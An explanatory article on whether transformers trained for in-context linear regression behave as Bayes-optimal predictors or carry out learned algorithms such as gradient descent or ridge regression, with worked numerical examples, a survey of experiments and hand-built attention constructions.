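# In-context regression in transformers: Bayes-optimal prediction or a learned algorithm?

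## What is in-context regression, and what do the two accounts claim?

In-context regression is the task of predicting a number y for a new input x from example pairs (x, y) in a model's prompt, with the model's weights fixed. It is a simple, fully specified case of in-context learning, the ability of language models such as GPT-3 to pick up a task from a few examples. For instance, after reading a few French words with their English translations, such a model can translate the next French word without any change to its weights. Researchers study in-context regression mostly in transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Because linear regression is well understood, they can calculate the best possible prediction for any prompt and compare the network's prediction with it.

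Two accounts describe what a trained transformer does in this setting. On the Bayesian account, it predicts like a statistician who knows in advance how likely each possible task is and updates on the examples. On the algorithmic account, its layers carry out a known fitting procedure, such as gradient descent or ridge regression. The two accounts usually answer different questions, which explains much of their apparent disagreement, though papers often present them as rivals.

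### The set-up

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the set-up that many later experiments share. For each training prompt, they draw a weight vector w, which defines the task. It has d entries, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They draw the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on in the same way, and compute each output as the dot product w·x (multiply matching entries, then add). The prompt lists the inputs and outputs in turn, but not w, and ends with a new x, whose output y the model has to predict.

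Garg and colleagues mostly used exact outputs, with d = 20. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, add noise to every output:

y = w·x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

Their standard case has d = 8, at most 16 examples in the prompt and σ² = 0.25. The noise matters because without it, d examples almost always determine w exactly, and from then on every sound method gives the same answer. Noisy examples leave w uncertain, so the prediction depends on how much weight the model gives them.

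Training starts from a transformer with random weights. Each step gives the network a batch of new prompts, each with its own new w, and adjusts the weights to lower the squared error (prediction − y)², averaged over the positions in the prompt where the network predicts a y. Garg and colleagues ran 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each, so they trained their model on 32 million different tasks. They then froze the weights and tested the model on values of w that had not appeared in training.

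Nobody disputes that training adjusts the network's weights by a form of gradient descent, over hundreds of thousands of steps. The algorithmic account is instead about the forward pass, a single run of the trained network from prompt to prediction with its weights fixed. Its strongest version holds that something equivalent to gradient descent on an estimate of w takes place in the activations during that pass.

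### What a transformer does with the prompt

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. Here it is a vector of numbers. Garg and colleagues give each x and each y its own token, padding y with zeros to the length of x, and a learned linear map turns each token into a vector of 256 numbers.

Attention moves information between tokens. The network multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, which gives a set of scores. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the corresponding values. In the models discussed here, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the prediction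 at x₃ cannot use y₃. A single forward pass therefore gives a prediction at every x in the prompt, based on no examples at x₁, one example at x₂, and so on.

A layer consists of an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Garg and colleagues' standard model has 12 layers, and Raventós and colleagues' has 8. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. A final linear map computes the prediction from the residual stream at the last x.

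The residual stream makes the algorithmic account plausible. If an early layer writes a rough estimate of w, or some quantity that stands in for one, into the stream, a later layer can read and improve it. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) compares depth to running time, with successive layers as successive steps of a procedure.

### The predictor with the lowest squared error

The training objective is squared error, and from that alone one can derive the function that a perfectly trained network must compute. Write S for the whole prompt, meaning the n pairs and the new x. Write m for E[y | S], the average of y over all the tasks and noise values that could have produced this prompt, each counted by its probability given S. For any guess f,

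E[(f − y)² | S] = (f − m)² + E[(m − y)² | S].

To check this, split f − y into (f − m) + (m − y) and square it. The cross term 2(f − m)(m − y) averages to zero because the average of y given S is m. The last term on the right does not depend on f, and the first term is zero when f = m. The guess m is therefore best for each prompt, and so also on average over prompts.

Statisticians call m the posterior mean of y. Since y = w·x + ε, and the noise in the new y averages to zero whatever the examples were, m equals E[w | S]·x. The optimal prediction is therefore the dot product of the new x with the average of w, where each possible w is weighted by its probability given the examples.

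The result depends on the prior over tasks, that is, on the probability of each w before any example arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed outputs under that w. For w drawn from N(0, I), the prior is proportional to exp(−|w|²/2), and with normal noise the likelihood is proportional to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/2σ²). The product is

p(w | S) ∝ exp( −[ Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + σ²|w|² ] / 2σ² ).

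The expression in square brackets is quadratic in w, so the posterior is again a normal distribution. The mean of a normal distribution sits at its peak, and the peak is where the bracket is smallest. Now the bracket is a familiar object: the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on the size of w. Minimizing it is ridge regression with penalty σ². Setting its derivative to zero gives

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

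where the rows of X are the n inputs, y is the vector of outputs and I is the identity matrix.

If the prior has variance τ² instead of 1, the penalty becomes σ²/τ², the form used in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022). More noise increases the shrinkage towards zero, and a wider prior reduces it. A different prior gives a different predictor. For example, when the training set holds only a finite list of M tasks, the posterior mean is a weighted average of those M task vectors, called the memorizing predictor. So "Bayes-optimal" is incomplete until one names the prior. Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in their title to describe models that come close to ridge regression. Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under the normal prior, but they mean non-Bayesian with respect to the finite list.

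This derivation establishes the target of training, but a real network is guaranteed to reach it only with enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimization. The derivation also leaves open how a network that reaches the target computes its predictions.

### Least squares and gradient descent

Least squares chooses the w that minimizes Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)², with no penalty on the size of w. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many vectors fit the data perfectly, and the usual convention is to take the shortest. As σ² goes to zero, the ridge predictor approaches this solution, so Garg and colleagues could treat least squares as the optimal reference for their noise-free prompts.

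Gradient descent gets to the least-squares answer by small moves. Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss. Its slope at w is Xᵀ(Xw − y), and each step moves w against the slope by a step size η:

w ← w − ηXᵀ(Xw − y).

From w = 0, the first step gives w = ηXᵀy, and the prediction for a new x is then η times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Each example's output counts in proportion to how well its input lines up with the new one, and attention without the softmax (linear attention) can form just such a sum. With a small enough step size, further steps converge to least squares, and a start from zero leads to the shortest solution where there are many. Stopping early leaves w too close to zero, so an early stop has an effect much like that of a ridge penalty. (Some papers divide the loss by n. Their step sizes are n times larger for the same movement.)

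### One example in one dimension

Suppose d = 1, σ² = 0.25, the prior is N(0, 1), and the prompt holds the pairs (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8). The prediction depends on these pairs only through the sum of x², which is 1 + 4 = 5, and the sum of xy, which is 1.2 + 3.6 = 4.8.

Least squares gives w = 4.8/5 = 0.96. Ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal here, gives 4.8/5.25 = 0.914. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 starts at 0 and moves to 0.48, then 0.72, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.93. Each step halves the remaining distance to 0.96, because 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

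Gradient descent therefore passes the Bayes-optimal value between its fourth and fifth steps as it converges to least squares. A network that answered 0.91 for this prompt would be consistent with both accounts. Its average loss would do little to distinguish them. At x = 1 the best achievable expected squared error is about 0.298, nearly all of it noise, and using the least-squares estimate raises that to about 0.300, an increase of less than one per cent. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a study of transformer prediction on symbol sequences, makes the general point that good average loss alone does not establish Bayesian behaviour.

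One can even arrange an exact tie. A single gradient step of size 1/5.25 from w = 0 lands on 0.914 precisely. But that step size suits only prompts whose x² sum to 5, and a prompt with less data breaks the tie, as well as the near-ties above:

| Method | w from both pairs | w from (1, 1.2) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.25 | 0.914 | 0.96 |
| Gradient descent, 4 steps of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
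| Gradient descent, 5 steps of 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Gradient descent, 1 step of 1/5.25 | 0.914 | 0.23 |

With one example, the methods differ by far more than any plausible measurement error. So agreement between a network and a reference predictor is only as informative as the prompts used to check it. Most of the evidence for telling the methods apart comes from under-determined prompts, which have few examples relative to d, and Akyürek and colleagues rely on them for this reason.

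### What each account claims

The Bayesian account is usually a claim about the mapping from prompt to prediction: a transformer trained on tasks from some prior learns to output approximately the posterior mean under a prior. Raventós and colleagues trace the idea to Xie and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that a language model learns a prior over latent tasks in training and uses the prompt to infer which task it faces. Zhao describes the result as amortized inference, meaning that the network does the work of inference once, during training, and then reuses the learned input-output map without running Bayes' rule over an explicit prior. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) has a sweeping title, but its regression evidence concerns only outputs. It compares the transformer's predictions, and the coefficients they imply, with a closed-form Bayes predictor.

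The algorithmic account concerns the steps a transformer takes to reach its prediction. Akyürek and colleagues hypothesize that the transformer encodes a smaller model in its activations, here an estimate of w, and updates that model as more examples appear in the prompt. Evidence for this account has to come from inside the network, either as intermediate quantities such as Xᵀy or as weights that match a known construction.

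The neuroscientist David Marr drew this distinction for information-processing systems in general. His computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, and his algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that produce or approximate that solution. A third level, implementation, covers the physical realization, which for a network means its units and weights. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models and places Bayesian models at the computational level.

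On this reading, both accounts can be true of one network. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs a transformer with hand-set weights that runs an algorithm approximating ridge regression to any desired precision, and therefore predicts almost Bayes-optimally on linear-regression prompts with normal priors. But even perfect agreement with ridge regression on every prompt would not show which algorithm a network runs, because many procedures compute the same function. Inverting XᵀX + σ²I directly, updating the inverse one example at a time, and running gradient descent on the penalized loss until it converges all give the same ŵ.

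The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between a model's outputs and the algorithm that produces them. Akyürek and colleagues ask in their title what learning algorithm a transformer uses, but they assign their comparisons of outputs to Marr's computational level and address the algorithmic level only when they look for intermediate quantities in the hidden states. Raventós and colleagues report an "algorithmic phase transition" based on predictions, and state that they do not study the mechanism. In both papers, "the model implements ridge regression" often means that the model's outputs are close to those of ridge regression.

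### The stronger forms

Each account also has a more ambitious version, and here real conflict is possible.

The strong Bayesian claim is that the network represents a posterior over w internally, including its spread as well as its mean, and updates it by Bayes' rule. In the one-dimensional example, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0.914 and variance 0.25/5.25 = 0.048, or a standard deviation of about 0.22. A network could output 0.914·x, which matches the posterior mean, without representing the standard deviation.

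*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) shows that comparing only means can miss important differences between posteriors. Its example uses d = 2, a single observation, x = (1, 1) with y = 1, and two priors. One is normal, and the other is a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts part of its probability on coefficients at or near zero. Both posteriors have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the new input (1, −1). But the distribution of y has one peak under the normal prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior, as expected if one coefficient probably accounts for the whole output and the data do not determine which. Training a network only to output a single number under squared error does not reward it for representing this difference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) raises a related worry about language, where nobody knows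 the true posterior and a Bayesian computation is very hard to distinguish from a learned heuristic that imitates one.

The strong algorithmic claim is that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues state as their first hypothesis that the forward pass performs gradient-based optimization of an implicit loss built from the examples in the prompt. In the simplest version, each layer performs one step. Their main evidence comes from transformers that use only linear attention, and they expect such results to explain a limited part of what full transformers do. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that trained transformers implement a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss (here the matrix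 XᵀX) as well as its slope, and so needs far fewer steps when some directions are much steeper than others.

A network cannot easily satisfy both strong claims. Plain gradient descent carries a single estimate of w from step to step, with no measure of uncertainty. It is also not Bayes-optimal in general. In the example, the optimum is 0.914, but four steps of size 0.1 give 0.90 and infinitely many steps give 0.96. Learned step sizes can narrow the gap on typical prompts, and adding the ridge penalty to the loss removes it in the limit of many steps. But either change makes the claim less about gradient descent on the examples' squared error and more about solving ridge regression iteratively.

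Small departures from optimal prediction therefore deserve more attention than they tend to get. Ku and colleagues point out that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only approximates it, because the places where the system departs from the model indicate what needs to be explained by the procedure it uses. If a network matches ridge regression exactly, the match doesn't show which steps it takes. If a four-layer network answered 0.90 to the two-example prompt and 0.41 to the one-example prompt, its errors would be those of four gradient steps, a kind of evidence for the algorithmic account that an exact match can't provide.

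## How closely do trained transformers match the Bayes-optimal predictor?

When every training prompt has a fresh w, a large enough transformer comes very close to the Bayes-optimal predictor on problems where that predictor has a simple formula. Transformers fall short on some problems where finding the optimum requires a search, or where the network is small for the task. Published comparisons can obscure this difference because many compare the network with a good standard method rather than with the optimum.

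### Linear regression in 20 dimensions

Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by the input dimension d, so always predicting 0 gives an expected error of 1. On their noise-free prompts, the best predictor is minimum-norm least squares. With d = 20, its expected error after n ≤ 20 examples is 1 − n/20, the fraction of the weight vector's dimensions that the examples leave undetermined. This is 0.5 after ten examples and 0 after twenty.

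The transformer trained by Garg and colleagues performs comparably to least squares at every prompt length they tried. Its error is 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, against exactly 0 for least squares. Two simpler methods, averaging the outputs of the nearest inputs and estimating w by the average of yᵢxᵢ, do far worse. Garg and colleagues also took the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to the new x, which for a linear predictor is the weight vector. It pointed almost exactly along the optimal estimate of w, even with fewer than 20 examples. Recall of training tasks can't explain the model's accuracy, because even the best of the 32 million training vectors would give an error of about 0.2 on a new task.

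The match is not exact, though. An error of 0.02 means the model typically misses by 14 per cent of the usual size of y (the square root of 0.02), and an error of 0.0006 means a miss of about 2.4 per cent. Twenty examples in 20 dimensions is a hard case because X is then square and sometimes close to singular, so small errors in the calculation become large errors in w.

### Sparse weights and decision trees

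Garg and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of function, including one in which only three of the 20 entries of w are non-zero. They compared it with Lasso, a version of least squares that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The transformer's error is 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso. Ordinary least squares would have errors of 0.75 and 0.5, so the network evidently learned in training to exploit the sparsity of the tasks, as the Bayesian account predicts.

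But Lasso is not Bayes-optimal here. There are 1,140 ways to choose three entries out of 20. Four noise-free examples give four equations for three unknown weights, and a wrong choice of entries almost never satisfies them all. A predictor that tried every choice would find w after four examples and make no error from then on, whereas the transformer's error after five is 0.58. That search relies on the outputs being exact, which is a demanding requirement for a network. Even so, on this problem the transformer looks much more like an efficient standard method than an ideal Bayesian predictor.

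Nobody has computed the Bayes-optimal error for decision trees. Each tree checks the sign of one coordinate of x at each of four levels and ends at one of 16 leaves, whose value comes from a normal distribution. After 100 examples, the transformer's error is 0.12, compared with 0.80 for a standard method that grows one tree greedily and 0.62 for XGBoost, which adds up many small trees. When Garg and colleagues gave these two methods only the signs of the coordinates, their errors fell to 0.50 and 0.31, respectively. The transformer's lead is not surprising, because it could learn the depth and thresholds from millions of training trees. Its result means that the Bayes-optimal error is at most 0.12, but how much lower it is remains unknown.

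### Two measures of agreement

Researchers measure agreement either as a gap in loss or as a distance between predictions. For the gap, they subtract the reference predictor's average loss from the network's. For the distance, they give both the same prompts and average the squared difference between their answers. When the reference is the posterior mean m, and the prompts come from the training distribution, the two measures coincide. The decomposition of squared error that shows m to be optimal also gives, for any predictor f,

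loss(f) − loss(m) = E[(f − m)²].

Even then a small gap can mislead, as in the one-dimensional example. With σ² = 0.25, a gap of 0.0025 is one per cent of the noise variance, but it means the predictions typically differ by 0.05. An average over all prompt lengths can also hide a large disagreement on short prompts when agreement on long ones is close. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) therefore reports the loss separately for each number of examples.

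When the reference is not optimal, the equation no longer holds. Suppose the best prediction is 1.0, the network predicts 0.8 and the reference predicts 1.2. Each has an excess loss of 0.04, so their losses are equal, but the squared distance between their predictions is 0.16. A transformer and Lasso can therefore have similar losses without making similar predictions.

The distance between two linear predictors can be computed from their weights. With inputs from N(0, I), the average squared difference between the predictions of weight vectors a and b is |a − b|². Panwar and colleagues use a method from Akyürek and colleagues to find the weights implied by a network's predictions. They keep the examples fixed, collect predictions for 2d new inputs and solve for w, which they can then compare with the Bayes-optimal weights.

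How close a transformer appears to be to the Bayes-optimal predictor also depends on the test cases. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with an exact Bayes estimator on a related statistical problem in which the prior itself is uncertain. It uses test cases where even the Bayes estimator does clearly worse than a method given the true prior. The gap between the transformer and the Bayes estimator was small relative to the gap between the Bayes estimator and that method. But choosing hard cases makes the second gap large, so the result doesn't show that the first gap is small in absolute terms.

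### Why training should lead to the Bayes predictor

The theoretical case for agreement is older than these experiments. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made it in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* for meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. The training program draws a task, then draws data from it. Given the examples so far, the next y is therefore a random draw from the posterior predictive distribution, the distribution of y averaged over all tasks, weighted by their posterior probability. Nobody has to calculate this distribution, because the sampling already produces tasks and data in the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered and describe the result as turning a hard inference problem into a regression problem.

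Squared error rewards the network only for the mean of this distribution. Under log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the y that occurred, the target is the whole distribution. If p is the posterior predictive distribution and q the network's, then

E[−log q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p), the entropy of p, does not depend on the network. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

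Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

As with the posterior mean, the guarantee requires unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimization. Aswadi and colleagues point out that these conditions fail in practice. Sampling fresh tasks at every step is about as close to unlimited data as training can get, whereas using a finite list of tasks changes the optimum. Garg and colleagues found an effect of capacity in models ranging from 0.2 to 9.5 million parameters, with error falling as the model grows and rising with d.

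In their 50-dimensional experiment, the loss hardly moved in 500,000 steps when training began at full difficulty. When training began with inputs in 5 dimensions and added one every 2,000 steps, the same architecture got close to the optimum. The network therefore had enough capacity, and training at full difficulty failed because of optimization.

### Priors with a known optimum

Panwar and colleagues gave the Bayesian account a harder test than ordinary linear regression provides. They kept the architecture and training of Garg and colleagues and changed the prior, often to one whose posterior mean they could compute exactly.

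Their clearest case is a mixture of two normal priors with d = 10. The first regression weight is either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the other nine come from N(0, 1). For a mixture of priors, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the posterior means under each prior. Each prior counts in proportion to its original probability times the density it gives to the observed examples.

A single example with x = (0.5, 1, 0, …, 0) and y = 1 moves the posterior mean of the first weight from 0 to about 2.7. If the first weight is 3, y comes from N(1.5, 1), and if it is −3, y comes from N(−1.5, 1). The observed y is e³, or about 20, times as likely in the first case, so the probabilities of 3 and −3 become 0.95 and 0.05.

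The transformer's errors and implied weights match those of this predictor almost exactly at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues then built prompts in which the first coordinate of every example is zero, so the examples carry no information about the sign of the first weight. The implied first weight stayed near 0 as the prompt grew. When they trained a model with 3 twice as likely as −3, the implied first weight stayed near 1, the mean under those probabilities (3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3).

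This result is much stronger evidence than a match in average loss. A model that picked the more likely task and then solved it would set the first weight to 3 or −3, and ordinary least squares would leave it at 0 under both priors. Panwar and colleagues think the result challenges the view that models first recognize a task and then solve it. It rules out that the model commits to one task, at least in its outputs, but the network could still compute two estimates and average them in a later layer.

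Agreement in their other experiments depends on the problem and on the size of the network:

| Tasks | Reference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior on w, with equal or very unequal variances, d = 20 | exact | close in loss and in implied weights |
| w as a 4 × 4 matrix of low rank | sampled | close, sometimes slightly better than the reference |
| Sums of sines and cosines up to frequency 10 | exact | close with 12 layers, much closer with 18 or 21 |
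| Sums of step-shaped functions (Haar wavelets) | exact | error of 0.18 against 0.07 after 32 examples; a 24-layer model matches |
| Sums of fixed random cosines, 10-dimensional x | exact | much worse than the optimum, little gain after about 15 examples |

No predictor can beat the true optimum on average, so where the transformer does slightly better than the sampled reference, the reference must be inexact, as Panwar and colleagues note. The same caution applies to their tests in which every entry of w is +1 or −1, because they sampled the posterior there too. In exact arithmetic, a single noise-free example almost always identifies such a w, yet with d = 20 the transformer's implied weights begin to look like +1s and −1s only after about ten examples.

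The network fails most clearly on random cosines when x has ten dimensions. It solves this problem in one or four dimensions, even with many cosines, so the number of unknown weights is not the obstacle. Since the cosines stay fixed throughout training, the network has to learn them as well as the regression on top of them, and in ten dimensions it may be failing to learn the cosines.

Panwar and colleagues also trained single models on mixtures of tasks, including linear functions with decision trees, and decision trees with small neural networks. These models did about as well on each kind of task as a transformer trained on that kind alone. This result is weaker than the one for normal priors because the reference is another transformer, which may itself fall short of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

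They suggest that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a network of limited size can achieve, which would explain the shortfalls in small networks and connect the two accounts. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments treat the transformer as a black box.

### Networks trained to output a full distribution

Some researchers deliberately train transformers to be Bayesian predictors. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks, which output a distribution for y instead of a single number. Training requires only a prior that one can sample from. Each training step draws a function from the prior, generates a dataset from it, hides some of the outputs and trains the network by log loss to predict them. To represent the distribution, Müller and colleagues divide the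 range of y into intervals that are equally likely under the prior, and the network assigns a probability to each.

By the equation for log loss, the network's loss equals its average divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution plus a constant. A lower loss therefore always means a closer match, even when we can't compute the exact distribution, but then we don't know how large the remaining divergence is.

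Müller and colleagues first tested the network on Gaussian processes, for which the exact Bayesian prediction can be computed. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and nearby inputs usually have similar values. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones. Its loss was very close to the optimum on datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and moved closer with more training. They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions uncertain too, so that the prediction no longer had an exact formula. In this case, the network reached a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

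TabPFN, developed by Prior Labs, applies this recipe to ordinary data tables. Its prior is a program that generates synthetic tables from random structural causal models, in which some columns depend on others through random functions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the size limit grew from 1,000 rows in the 2023 version to 10,000, 50,000 and then a million. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' own report, describes version 2 as the first model of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, on standard benchmarks. It claims that a single forward pass of version 3 outperforms every other model on the TabArena benchmark, including tuned combinations of models. The newest release is version 3.5. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) used it alongside version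 3 without changing the weights.

These claims concern accuracy on real tables, where nobody knows the true prior, so they don't measure how close TabPFN comes to a posterior predictive distribution. Good accuracy requires both a prior that suits real data and a network that approximates inference under it, and a benchmark score can't separate the two. In August, Prior Labs (2026) announced an option to calibrate TabPFN's regression distributions against held-out data, a step that an exact Bayesian predictor with the right prior wouldn't need.

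## Can a transformer's layers carry out gradient descent or ridge regression?

A transformer's layers can carry out either method with suitable weights. Researchers have constructed such weights by hand for both methods and several others, and proved that the resulting networks compute the intended predictions exactly or to a stated precision. The constructions differ a lot in their number of layers and in how closely they resemble the models that researchers train.

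### One gradient step in one attention layer

The simplest construction, by von Oswald and colleagues, uses one layer of linear attention for each step of gradient descent. At w = 0 the errors are just the outputs yᵢ, so, as the first section showed, a step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x_q is

w·x_q = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q).

Linear attention computes a sum of this form. The token for x_q receives the sum of the examples' values, each multiplied by the dot product of that example's key with the token's query. If the keys are xᵢ, the query is x_q and the values are yᵢ, this sum is Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q). Multiplying it by η gives the prediction after one gradient step.

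Simple weights can produce these keys, queries and values. Each example is one token, (xᵢ, yᵢ), with d + 1 entries, and the new input is the token (x_q, 0). The key and query matrices keep the x entries and set the y entry to zero. The value matrix keeps only the y entry. A last matrix scales the sum by η, and the result is added to the y entry of the receiving token.

For the two examples from the first section, (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), with η = 0.1 and x_q = 1, the dot products are 1 and 2. The prediction is therefore 0.1 × (1.2 × 1 + 1.8 × 2) = 0.48, the same as after one step of ordinary gradient descent.

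With softmax, the same scores would become the weights 0.27 and 0.73, and the output would be the weighted average of the two y values, 1.64. For x_q = −1, the gradient-descent prediction changes sign to −0.48, but a softmax average of 1.2 and 1.8 always lies between them. This is why von Oswald and colleagues drop the softmax, their only departure from standard attention.

### Repeating the step without storing w

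A second gradient step starts from the new w, which no token in this network holds. The network can do without it because the slope depends on w only through the residuals, rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ. A step changes w by η Σ rᵢxᵢ, so the residual of example j changes as follows:

r_j ← r_j − η Σ rᵢ (xᵢ·x_j).

This is the same attention sum as before, with the residuals as values and x_j in place of x_q. One attention head can therefore update every example at once, replacing each yᵢ with its new residual. The next layer treats these residuals as if they were the original outputs and takes another gradient step, again starting from zero weights. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as a gradient step that updates the data instead of the weights.

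The minus sign also applies to the token for x_q. Its y entry starts at 0 and collects −w·x_q, so a final multiplication by −1 gives the prediction. In the example, the y entries develop like this:

| | Example (1, 1.2) | Example (2, 1.8) | New input x_q = 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.72 | 0.84 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| After layer 2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | −0.72 | 0.72 |
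| After layer 3 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.84 | 0.84 |

The second layer adds 0.1 × (0.72 × 1 + 0.84 × 2) = 0.24 to the first prediction of 0.48, which gives 0.72. These predictions exactly match those of gradient descent, and a network with k layers takes k steps.

The construction depends on several conditions that ordinary transformers don't meet. One is that no token, including x_q's own, can attend to the token for x_q. This makes no difference in the first layer, because that token's y entry is 0. By the second layer the entry is −0.48, and without a mask the token would act as a third example, making the prediction 0.67 instead of 0.72.

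Each example must also be able to attend to all the others, but in Garg and colleagues' models a token can't attend to later ones. The update to the first example's residual then leaves out the second example's contribution, so the residual becomes 1.08 instead of 0.72 and the second-layer prediction is 0.76. If x and y are separate tokens, as in Garg and colleagues' prompts, an earlier layer has to combine them.

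The step size is a subtler problem because it is part of the fixed weights, so the same η applies to every prompt. Suppose a prompt contains ten examples with x = 2. The sum of x² is 40, and each step with η = 0.1 multiplies the error in w by 1 − 0.1 × 40 = −3, so the estimate diverges. A designer has to choose η for the most extreme prompt, which makes progress slow on the others. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training can instead find the step size that works best on average for a given number of layers.

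Linear attention can also speed up later gradient descent steps. In the same layer that updates the y entries, it can replace each input x_j with x_j − γ Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·x_j), which shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. Suppose XᵀX has the eigenvalues 10 and 1, so the loss curves ten times as much in one direction as in the other. With γ = 0.05, the transformed inputs have the eigenvalues 2.5 and 0.9, so a single step size works much better for both directions. Von Oswald and colleagues call this a curvature correction and found that trained networks use a simple form of it.

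### Ridge regression in many steps

Akyürek and colleagues used a more ordinary transformer, with feed-forward layers and softmax attention only to earlier tokens. They showed that one layer is enough for each of four basic operations: copying entries from one token to a later one, multiplying two matrices stored in a token, dividing by a stored number, and applying a linear map. They then chained these operations into one gradient step on a single example, with a ridge penalty. The number of layers this step needs doesn't depend on d, while the length of the token vectors grows in proportion to d.

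Taking a gradient step on each example in turn gives a different result from taking one step on all of them together. In the running example without a penalty, a step of 0.1 on (1, 1.2) gives w = 0.12, and a further step on (2, 1.8) gives 0.43, whereas one step on both examples together gives 0.48. Using the examples one at a time also takes about n times as many layers for n examples. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model does well after 40 examples, so it can't be working through them one at a time.

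*Transformers as Statisticians* gives a construction with an explicit error bound for the whole ridge prediction. Each token holds x, y, the current estimate of w and a marker that distinguishes the examples from the new input. In the attention step, the score between a token and example i is the error w·xᵢ − yᵢ, and the value is xᵢ. The weighted sum is therefore the gradient of the loss, which the layer subtracts from the stored w. A last layer computes w·x_q. In von Oswald and colleagues' network, the scores instead compare inputs, and the values are the errors.

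*Transformers as Statisticians* replaces softmax in attention with ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and then divides by the number of examples. Two heads recover the plain score, because any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). This represents the slope of the loss exactly for squared error, but the network needs more heads to approximate the slope for other losses, such as that of logistic regression.

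The number of layers depends on how evenly the loss curves. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX + σ²I, let B be the largest prediction that ridge regression could make on the permitted prompts, and let ε be the permitted error. Then a network with

2κ ln(B/ε) + 1

layers, with the first term rounded up, comes within ε of the ridge prediction on every prompt that respects the limits, using at most three heads per layer. The penalty helps here, because it keeps κ finite even when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

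Bai and colleagues call such bounds mild, and in one respect they are, because making ε ten times smaller adds only 4.6κ layers. But for κ = 10, B = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 126 layers, far more than the 8 or 12 in the models that researchers train on this problem. When the prior on w and the inputs are both normal, a number of layers proportional to ln(1/ε) is enough to bring the average loss within ε of the Bayes-optimal loss.

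*Transformers as Statisticians* proves that for convex losses, such as squared error, the errors from approximate gradient descent steps grow at most linearly with depth. If each layer's step is off by at most δ, the estimate of w after L steps is off by at most Lδ. For non-convex losses the error can grow exponentially with depth.

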